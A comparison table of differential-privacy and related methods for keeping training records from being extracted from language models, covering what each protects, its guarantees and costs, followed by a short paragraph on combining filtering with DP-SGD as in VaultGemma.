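| Approach | Who gets protection, and from whom | What the guarantee covers | A secret in one record | A secret in many records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on gradients (DP-SGD) | Training records, from anyone who sees only the model, including its weights | Any attack, within epsilon and delta | Practically safe if hard to guess | Weaker with each copy | Very large batches, weaker model |
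| Word-by-word noise, local DP | Contributors, from everyone, even the trainer if they add the noise themselves | Each word, with epsilon adding up over a passage | Long passages rarely survive, single words may | Copies reveal the original | Badly damaged text |
| DP synthetic text | Source records, from readers and later models | The same as for the generator | As for DP-SGD | As for DP-SGD | Limited by what the generator learned |
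| DP answers (PMixED) | Training records, from users without the weights | A fixed number of tokens | Bounded as in other DP methods | Weaker with each copy | Private data contributes less as tokens add up |
| Noise based on disagreement | Membership in the real subset, from users without the weights | Average information about membership | Membership hidden, text may come out | Adapters may agree, so no noise | About five times slower |
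| LoRA, Goldfish loss, weight editing, extra layers | Whatever the developer tested, mostly from ordinary prompts | Nothing | Often much less extraction | Reduced, but often still the easiest to extract | Usually small |

A developer can combine several of these approaches, including deduplication and user-level DP. Google DeepMind, for example, filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training data before applying DP-SGD. Filtering helps most with details that occur in many records, if the software recognises them, and DP then covers what the filter missed.
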